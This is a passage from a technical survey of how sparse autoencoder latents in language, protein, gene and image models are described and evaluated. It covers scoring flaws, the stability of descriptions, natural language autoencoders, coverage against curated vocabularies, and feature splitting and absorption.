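The descriptions of latents from the random models can be accurate. These latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, because even a random network passes on some information about which token it received. If a latent fires only on "Tuesday", then "the word Tuesday" describes it accurately, and a scorer can easily confirm this. In the trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but the average score didn't reflect this difference. The result means that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, though Heap and colleagues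 don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

Some scores also have trouble recognising a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity checks, which remove some correct labels from a concept or add the label to random inputs. A sound measure should drop in both cases. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 10,000 passages:

| The description fits | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
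|---|---|---|
| exactly those 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| only 50 of them | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| all 100, plus 100 others | 0.67 | 0.995 |

The broad description is wrong for half the passages it covers, but balanced accuracy hardly changes because the 100 errors are only about 1% of the 9,900 inactive passages. Detection with random passages has the same weakness, because a random sample of ten inactive passages would contain, on average, only 0.1 passages that the description wrongly covers.

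### Scoring without reading the description

The test items can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. In each test, a language model had to say whether the marked tokens in each passage fitted the description. In the activating passages, the software marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. For the inactive passages, it set the number of marks by counting every active token in the activating ones, however weak. The inactive passages therefore had more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

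In one test, every activating passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so counting marks classified all 25 correctly. Over 1,001 tests, a rule based only on mark counts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of marks in the inactive passages. Language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. A version of the rule that inferred the number from the unlabelled test items reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Its advantage was unclear on a small set of Gemma tests.

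Simulation had a similar problem. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation in the middle. Always predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the number and position of marks no longer revealed the answer. The accuracy of the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so the model seems to have been using the descriptions rather than the shortcut. Chen also tested simulation on passages cut at random positions, using Jev, a commercial model that picks from a set of declared answers. The correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents, which shows that the descriptions carry information about their latents.

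The study therefore casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on comparisons between them. The fuzzing score was 0.84, but a rule that ignores the description got 0.97 on the same items. Chen did not find that the cues changed which latents or dictionaries scored higher, though the test was not very sensitive. Chen recommends publishing the best score that a rule can get without the description, cutting passages at random positions, and giving active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks. For simulation, researchers should also report how well the scorer ranks tokens within a passage, since it can gain credit just by telling active passages from inactive ones.

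### How much do descriptions vary?

Feldhus and Kopf warn that a description's wording depends heavily on the prompt and the explainer, but few studies have measured by how much. The most direct figures come from van der Ben and colleagues, who described the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They turned each description into a vector with a small language model and measured the cosine similarity of pairs, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

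| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording (deliberate paraphrases) | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| The random draw of activating passages | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| The explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| The collection of texts | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Changing the explainer alters a description more than drawing new passages does, and both alter it more than a paraphrase does. A similarity score of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the descriptions of two unrelated latents would be on the same scale. The score can also hide an important difference, since "expired passports" and "valid passports" share most of their meaning but make opposite predictions. The wording also varies systematically between latents, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) links some of that variation to whether a latent reappears in another training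 run.

The scores were less stable than the descriptions. For one latent, five draws of passages produced nearly identical descriptions (average similarity 0.964), but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Across all latents in the smaller model, consistent differences between latents accounted for about 18% of the variation in detection scores when the draw changed, and 75% when the explainer changed. The ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

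Small tests are probably part of the reason. With ten active and ten inactive passages and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone gives the detection score a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging over many latents can reduce this error, but a researcher who picks the single best-described latent for an experiment may be picking one that scored well by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that pipeline choices together affected the scores more than the type of SAE did, so a small difference between two papers' scores may not reflect any difference between their dictionaries.

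### Trying to prove a description wrong

Most proposed fixes treat a description as a hypothesis and look for evidence against it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies this to latents that appear to track reasoning. The researchers give a language model the tokens and examples that most strongly activate a latent. The language model proposes what the latent detects and writes two kinds of counterexample: texts without any reasoning that should still activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The researchers then run both through the model the latent came from. For example, "logical reasoning" is the wrong description for a latent that fires on "therefore" in a recipe but not on an argument that avoids the word.

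The right counterexamples for testing a description depend on the kind of feature it describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent for a grammatical pattern should still activate when the words change, but a latent for a particular word need not. They also discuss tests for descriptive collision, in which one description fits several unrelated latents. "Words in formal documents" might predict when a latent activates quite well and still be useless for finding that latent among thousands of others.

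Another repair is to describe a latent by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* derives descriptions from the words that a latent's direction promotes, or from the change in the model's predictions when researchers amplify the latent. To test a description, a judge reads three sets of texts and picks the one that matches it, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. This approach can also help describe latents that never fired in the sample and so have no activating passages. One supposedly dead latent promoted words about gaming, and the researchers used the resulting description to find inputs that activated it.

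What activates a latent can also differ from what it promotes. *From Input to Output* (2026) has an AI agent maintain three hypotheses for each latent, about what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are related. The agent revises them as it runs tests. One of its tools puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" to find which ones activate the latent. This covers rare words that a sample of ordinary text might miss, but not patterns that need a longer context.

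All these methods leave the final verdict to a language model or an automatic score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, bring people back in. Their system obtains descriptions from three explainers, scores each one in three ways, and displays where they agree. A reviewer then assigns the latent to one of five categories:

- The descriptions are right.
- They miss a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
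- They miss the context, such as the topic or tone.
- The latent has no coherent pattern to describe.
- The latent shares a concept with another latent, with no sensible boundary between them.

The last two are faults of the SAE, so a better description could not fix them. An ordinary low score doesn't distinguish them from faults of the explainer.

Three experts tried the system on a dictionary of 16,384 latents. They reviewed only a sample, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, so they add the scores as a second check.

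### Describing a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does away with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a word and writes a text $z$ about it. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the vector, giving $R(z)$. Training aims to make the average error small:

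$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}-R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

An SAE can only represent an activation as a combination of directions in its dictionary, whereas an NLA can describe it with any sentence. The NLA's reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its verbaliser writes several texts for one activation, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely.

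The loss doesn't require the description $z$ to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The system explains about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training, and 60% to 80% after the full procedure.

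An NLA's text describes one activation, at one token of one passage. It gives no lasting list of units to count or compare between models, so it doesn't replace the labels of a dictionary, but a small experiment in 2026 tried using NLA texts to write those labels. A language model wrote two sets of labels for 40 latents of a Gemma 3 SAE, one from the five passages that activated each latent most strongly and the other from NLA texts about the activations in those passages. Both sets scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the experiment can't show whether either method is better. The passages used for scoring also activated the latents less strongly than those used for writing the labels, and sometimes had little in common with them. One latent's strongest passages were about selling on the website Redbubble, while a weaker one was about an Indian bandit.

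The results are more encouraging for single activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA text at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another case, the texts suggested that an early version of the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

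But NLA texts also contain false statements. A passage about a dynasty may produce a text that names a king who never appears in it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective can't rule this out, because a text can single out an activation without describing it correctly. The wrong king's name still indicates the right dynasty, which may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a measurement by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations revealed their contents more accurately than the texts did.

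Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions like the rabbit edit provide evidence beyond reconstruction, but they dispute how much. When an edited text changes the model's behaviour, the added vector may simply carry the new content into the model, much as a new instruction would. This shows that the model can use the information, but does not establish whether the original text described its state correctly.

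Tests with known answers avoid part of this problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages and checks whether NLA texts reveal the writer's native language, including when the model can't name it on request. Claims about what a model believes or plans have no known answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the texts for recurring themes, give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens, and confirm their findings by other methods.

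## How many features does a fixed vocabulary leave unnamed?

Coverage can mean the share of latents that get a name from the vocabulary, or the share of names in the vocabulary that match at least one latent. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, and 50 of the 100 names in a vocabulary match ten different latents each. Half of the names then have a matching latent, but 95% of the latents are unnamed.

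Biology is the best place to measure both kinds of coverage because its vocabularies existed before these models did, and curators have recorded which proteins or genes each concept applies to. In ordinary text, how reliably a latent fires on its concept is much harder to measure because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, an unbiased collection of texts about that concept is difficult to produce.

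### Proteins and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model learns from these chains much as an ordinary language model learns from text, and each amino acid is one token. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of the model ESM-2. Each layer produces 320 numbers per amino acid, and each SAE has 10,240 latents.

Simon and Zou took their vocabulary from Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the protein database UniProt. Its curators mark things such as binding sites, short motifs and domains, which are longer stretches that form a unit within a protein. Simon and Zou used the 433 concepts that were common enough to test in a sample of 50,000 proteins. They counted a latent as matching a concept if the F1 score for the pair was above 0.5 in both halves of the sample.

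Simon and Zou changed how they calculate recall for the F1 score, because a latent often fires on only a small part of what the curators marked. For example, one latent fires on two particular amino acids in tyrosine recombinase domains. It never fires in the wrong place, but the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so it misses nearly all of each one. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the latent fires anywhere in it, and this latent fires in all 45 domains in the test set.

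| Unit for counting recall | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Domains | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This latent would be unnamed under the usual count, but under the adjusted count it gets the name "tyrosine recombinase", which is correct though much less specific than what the latent tracks.

Even with this adjustment, most latents had no name. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, or 25% of the dictionary. Simon and Zou report a share of less than 20% across layers, which must be an overall figure because the best layer exceeds it. At most 143 concepts, a third of the list, had a matching latent in any one layer. Far fewer of the model's own neurons matched a concept, at most 46, and they covered only 15 concepts. The figures for latents are somewhat favourable because Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one that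 best matched the Swiss-Prot concepts.

As a control, they shuffled the weights of the protein model and trained new SAEs on it. None of the resulting latents matched a biological concept, although hundreds tracked single types of amino acid. Counting concept matches separates trained models from random ones much more clearly than the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied, because a latent for a single amino acid doesn't count as a match when the vocabulary consists of more complex concepts.

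Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, describe 1,200 randomly chosen latents in free text. For each latent, the model was given about 40 proteins that activated the latent to different degrees, along with their database entries. It then used its description to predict the latent's highest activation on each new protein. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

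The accuracy of a description hardly depended on how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11). This correlation would be much higher if free text worked only for latents that matched a concept on the list, so the descriptions must have captured many latents that didn't. They still relied on the database, because Claude read the proteins' entries both when writing the descriptions and when making predictions from them. The test also excluded latents with too few strongly activating proteins, and it did not measure whether the descriptions could predict where in a protein a latent would activate.

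Using a larger model mainly changes one kind of coverage. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compared the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 with the 3-billion-parameter version. They used 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, the same adjusted recall, and dictionaries of 20,480 latents. The last column below gives the number of matches divided by the dictionary size. This is an upper limit on the share of latents that match a concept, because a latent that matches two concepts counts twice.

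| Model and dictionary | Concepts with a latent | Matches | Latents with a name, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million, nested | 72 (15%) | 287 | 1.4% |
| 8 million, flat | 95 (20%) | 844 | 4.1% |
| 3 billion, flat | 233 (49%) | 2,461 | 12.0% |
| 3 billion, nested | 233 (49%) | 2,677 | 13.1% |

In the larger model, nearly half of the vocabulary had a latent, but at least 87% of the latents still had no name. Coverage also varied by type of concept. About 76% of the domains had a latent in that model, but only 5 or 6 of the 37 motifs did. Simon and Zou found latents for a larger share of their concepts in the same small model, so coverage must also depend on the layer, the SAE and the choice of concepts.

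### Genes and enrichment tests

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presents an atlas of latents from two single-cell foundation models, Geneformer and scGPT. Both models treat genes as tokens and learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The atlas has 82,525 latents from Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 from scGPT's 12 layers.

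The vocabulary came from five databases, including the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of terms for biological processes and functions, with a set of genes for each term. To label a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active on average and used an enrichment test to check whether any known gene set was over-represented among them.

Suppose that 200 of 20,000 genes take part in DNA repair. Twenty genes drawn at random would include 0.2 of them on average. The chance of drawing at least two is about 1.7%, and the chance of drawing at least four is about 0.004%. A program that tests thousands of gene sets will find many coincidences as unlikely as drawing two repair genes. Kendiukhov therefore applied a correction that aims to keep false matches to about 5% of all reported matches.

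At least one term passed the test for 52.4% of the Geneformer latents and 31.0% of the scGPT latents. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT may spread information more evenly across latents because it receives gene activity as continuous numbers, whereas Geneformer receives only a ranking. But the Geneformer SAEs were larger and were trained on a single cell line, while the scGPT SAEs were trained on immune, kidney and lung cells. These differences, rather than the models, may explain most of the gap between the rates.

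Kendiukhov then examined four layers of Geneformer to see whether the unnamed latents were just noise. Only 2% to 3% of them formed groups with similar top genes. Some groups corresponded to well-known biology, such as ribosomal proteins and the assembly of mitochondrial complexes, so in these cases the test probably missed a name that the databases could have supplied.

A second check used modules, which are groups of latents that tend to be active together. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unnamed latents belonged to a module that also contained named ones. However, each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, and they contain 96% to 99.5% of all latents, so almost any latent would share a module with a named one, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Latents may also be active together for statistical reasons unrelated to biology, and no experiment tested the connection by disturbing the cells. Kendiukhov concludes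 only that most unnamed latents are not random noise, which does not show that they are biologically meaningful.

Unnamed latents can still be important to the model's computation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off each of 4,065 latents in one Geneformer layer and recorded which latents in three later layers changed. Of the 20 latents with the most effects, 8 (40%) had no name, compared with 46% of all the latents traced. These figures don't support the conclusion of a blog post about this work, *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, that the latents that matter most disproportionately lack labels.

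The results do support a narrower warning that researchers who study only named latents will miss many influential ones, because whether a latent has a name is a poor predictor of how many effects it has. The blog post compares this to looking under a streetlight. Kendiukhov's earlier tracing had this problem because it covered 30 latents per layer, chosen for the quality of their annotations.

### Names that come too easily

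A high coverage rate may only mean that the test is lenient. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, also used the Gene Ontology, but with a different method. For each latent, the program compared gene activity in the cells where the latent was most active with gene activity in cells where it was inactive, then looked for terms that fitted the difference. It found at least one term for 82% of the active latents in a model called multiDGD and for 75% in a version of Geneformer.

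However, a latent can count as covered even when it has so many terms that a reader would struggle to say what it tracks. Latents had 95.5 terms each on average in multiDGD and 48.7 in Geneformer. Some terms applied to more than 2,500 latents, and the most common were broad ones about immune responses and signalling. In Kendiukhov's Geneformer atlas, the named latents had about eight terms each.

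The choice of vocabulary can have an even larger effect. In one layer of scGPT, 32.4% of the latents matched a term in the five databases, but 99.0% were enriched for at least one of 56 cell types. Most latents are probably somewhat more active in some cell types than in others, so a significant difference is easy to find even for a latent that does not represent a cell type.

Switching a latent off is a stricter test of its name. Kendiukhov did this for 50 of the best-annotated latents in one layer of Geneformer and compared the effect on genes in the annotated sets with the effect on other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, so the names generally predicted where the effects would be largest, but for 20 of the 50 latents the ratio was no higher than 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98, so the effect was about the same on both groups of genes, though this may be because the experiment used the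 same stand-in value for the activity of every gene.

### Images and ordinary language

No vocabulary for image models is as extensive as these databases, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing descriptions. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that fixed lists, which often contain only single words, work poorly for neurons in a network's middle layers. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, first captions the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A language model summarises what the captions share in five candidate descriptions. An image generator then produces ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a description largely by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

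Human raters chose descriptions from Bai and colleagues' method as the best more than twice as often as those from the strongest competing method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the methods also differ in other ways and one competitor, MILAN, writes free text too. Bai and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method. The descriptions got worse when they replaced the captions with a fixed set of concepts, which is more direct evidence that the fixed set itself was a limitation.

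Templeton and colleagues took lists of known things and checked whether their dictionaries for a language model had a separate latent for each item. They found that the dictionaries were incomplete and that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. The test is strict because a latent shared by several items does not count. For example, the smallest dictionary has a latent that responds to many popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge, without singling out any of them. The largest dictionary has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in particular.

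Enlarging a dictionary is an inefficient way to fill in the missing items. The largest of the three dictionaries has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fired in the test sample, because the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 65%. A missing latent also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In the image models that Klotz and colleagues tested, classifiers that used the whole activation found many attributes that no small set of latents captured.

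### Why does a latent have no name?

Sometimes the list omits a concept that experts already know. Simon and Zou found a latent for the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural pattern that has a name but no Swiss-Prot annotation. They also found a cluster of latents for glycosyltransferases, a known class of enzymes, that matched no concept on their list. Such gaps are common because curation is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025. The gaps are also uneven because, as Schuster notes, the Gene Ontology favours well-studied genes. To check for a gap, researchers can take a name from another database or from an expert and test it on new examples.

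A database can also contain the right concept but omit some of its instances. One latent in *InterPLM* fires on a motif called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. That protein does contain the motif, according to another database, InterPro. The F1 score counts a missing label like this as an error by the latent, so enough of them could push a good match below the cut-off.

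If the list has a name for something broader or narrower than the feature, the problem is granularity. The tyrosine recombinase latent would have gone unnamed for this reason under the usual count of recall. Three other latents all matched the beta barrels of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the first is specific to that family. The other two show the opposite mismatch, because they respond to beta barrels in general. With a few more errors, those two would have lost their name, although "beta barrel" would describe them well. If a latent's score rises sharply when researchers merge or divide categories, granularity was probably the problem.

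Other latents may have no name because the SAE has not separated the concepts. *ProtSAE*, by Liu, Lei and colleagues, reports that single units in protein SAEs often mix several concepts. No category would fit such a latent, and no short description would fit it well. Its activating examples should fall into unrelated groups, and a better SAE trained on the same activations should assign those groups to separate latents. In *InterPLM*, free-text descriptions worked about as well for latents that fitted the list poorly, which suggests that mixing is not the main reason protein latents lack names. However, that test predicted only one number per protein, so it might not reveal a mixture, especially if the description lists the mixture's parts.

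An unnamed latent may track something people have no concept for. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found latents that were useful for prediction but had no known function, and suggested that these latents may play a part in unknown mechanisms. Absence from a database is weak evidence that people lack the concept. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), 98.7% of the gene pairs the analysis produced were "novel", meaning that curated databases did not contain them. The paper warns that the pairs reflect genes that are active together, which such databases rarely record, so the figure does not imply new biology.

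To show convincingly that a latent represents an unknown concept, researchers would first have to rule out simpler explanations. They would then have to show that the latent follows a consistent pattern on new data, that switching it off changes the model's predictions in a specific way, and that the pattern corresponds to something real in a laboratory experiment. None of these studies sorted a random sample of unnamed latents by why they had no name, so it is unclear how many might represent unknown concepts and how many represent known concepts missing from the list.

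## How fine should the categories be?

Some latents go unnamed because every category on the list is too broad or too narrow for them. The right level of detail is hard to find because the latents change with the size of the dictionary, so a taxonomy that fits one dictionary may fit a larger or smaller one badly. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with cell types, which they keep splitting into finer types as measurements improve.

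### Splitting, absorption and composition

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for expired documents. In a larger dictionary, narrower latents may replace it, such as ones for expired passports, expired certificates and lapsed memberships. This is feature splitting. Under the eight categories from the first section, the original latent probably belonged to "time and quantity", but the new ones could go to law and government, computing and business. Time would then seem less important to an analyst comparing the two dictionaries, although the language model had not changed.

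In feature absorption, a general latent for expired documents still fires on most of them but not on expired passports, because a more specific latent for expired passports fires instead. The label "expired documents" still looks right, but anyone who uses the general latent to search for expired documents will miss the passports.

In composition, a single latent stands for a combination of properties that also occur separately. A small dictionary might have three latents for kinds of document (passport, visa, licence) and three for their status (valid, expired, pending). A larger one might instead have nine latents, one for each pair. The latent for expired passports then belongs under both documents and time, but a tree of categories has only one place for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with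 three colours and three shapes.

The sparsity penalty can favour absorption and composition even when they add no information. Suppose the activation for an expired passport is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, $\mathbf{e}$ for expiry and $\mathbf{p}$ for whatever is specific to passports. Two separate latents rebuild it exactly with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent with the direction $\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{p}$ also rebuilds it exactly, for a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$, because that direction has length $\sqrt{2}$. The general expiry latent must still fire on other expired documents, whose activation is just $\mathbf{e}$. If its encoder weights are $\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}$, it has a strength of 1 on those documents and 0 on expired passports. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the general latent no longer fires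 on every expired document.

The term "absorption" comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who produced the effect in artificial data with four features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present.

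They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. One latent seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction contains only a little of the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, so that part must have caused it.

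Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, across three language models, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general latent was completely off and a single other latent clearly dominated.

They consider ordinary splitting less serious. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lower-case l, both easy to find. But splitting can remove a useful category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the category that matters for the model's behaviour.

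One latent can also split into many narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

### Is there a right set of units?

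Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set more coarsely. If so, a taxonomy could aim to classify that set. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones), and they tested whether SAEs find one. Their experiments concern completeness and atomicity, but uniqueness also depends on whether retraining with a different random seed gives the same latents.

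To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked that information and the latent is novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there and should replace it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the closest direction in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 small, they counted latents below 0.7 as novel.

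The eight SAEs for this model ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Compared with the 768-latent SAE, the 1,536-latent SAE had 657 novel latents, or 43% of its total. One of them fires on "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Larger SAEs therefore add new features as well as finer versions of old ones. Some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they are combinations of those latents.

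To test whether SAE latents can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on activations. It represents each direction as a sum of about four parts on average, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein include science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that read only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

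The evidence against completeness is strong for dictionaries of these sizes, but the evidence against atomicity is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its parts don't fully reconstruct them. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. Shared parts also don't show that GPT-2 itself represents Einstein by combining them. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Klotz and colleagues similarly favoured moderate sizes for matching latents to a fixed vocabulary.

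Some later work tries to make latents more atomic. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the main SAE and the meta-SAE together, and penalises the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild from shared parts.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that atomic features exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few such features. They then prove, under some further conditions, that a dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers the most common features first and rarer ones as it grows. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in all larger ones, and a general latent that disappears through splitting should come back in a large enough one.

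One example is a model with features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with only one latent learns roughly "pet". With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent each feature separately.

Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing when the latents fire, which matters more for labels, gave figures of 60% and 66%. This is more persistence than the literature on splitting suggests. But 70% of 4,096 latents is only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so a taxonomy made for the small one would still need to cover many new latents.

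They also found general latents that disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on three groups of inputs in one of the models.

| Dictionary size | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionary also had 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the smaller two. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so they suspect that too strict a limit on active latents is the main cause of splitting.

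Chanin and colleagues are less optimistic, because changing the size and sparsity of their SAEs did not get rid of absorption. The two groups make different assumptions about feature strength. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, every feature that is present has a strength of 1, so a combined latent can replace the general one exactly, as in the calculation above. Peng and colleagues assume that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one. Suppose the activation is $\mathbf{e}+2\mathbf{p}$. The combined latent needs a strength of 2 to supply the passport part, but this also adds $2\mathbf{e}$, twice the amount in the activation. The general latent can't subtract the excess because strengths are never negative. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, so it is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth in a language model that generates text.

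### The vocabulary has its own level of detail

Labels also depend on how finely the vocabulary divides things, even if the dictionary of features stays the same. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. From a list of 20,000 common English words, they named each latent after the word whose CLIP vector was closest to the latent's direction.

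Two latents were named "bridge", although one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each latent got the right name. Two latents named "tree" were renamed "christmas tree" and "tree in field" in the same way.

Removing "bridge" from the list changed the names of the two latents labelled "bridge" to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. Without "tree", the other pair became "ornaments" and "branches". The new names are clearly worse descriptions, but they tell the latents in each pair apart, which "bridge" and "tree" did not. Removing "bridge" therefore raises the number of distinct labels for the first pair from one to two.

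These are selected examples, and Rao and colleagues don't report how many latents share a name. They suggest a larger vocabulary would improve the names considerably, but the method gives no reason to stop at "suspension bridge" rather than go on to "suspension bridge at night".

### Do latents form a tree?

A hierarchy keeps both broad and narrow categories and lets the user move between them, so it seems to avoid the need to choose a level. It works only if specific latents belong under general ones. Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for this, which can be illustrated with "tennis" as the parent and "tennis racket" as a child.

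| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each latent tracks |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" are related to one another |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strong as "tennis racket" |
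| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, at least one of its children usually does too |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" gets stronger as its active children do |

The score for activation implication is the probability that the parent $p$ fires given that the child $c$ does:

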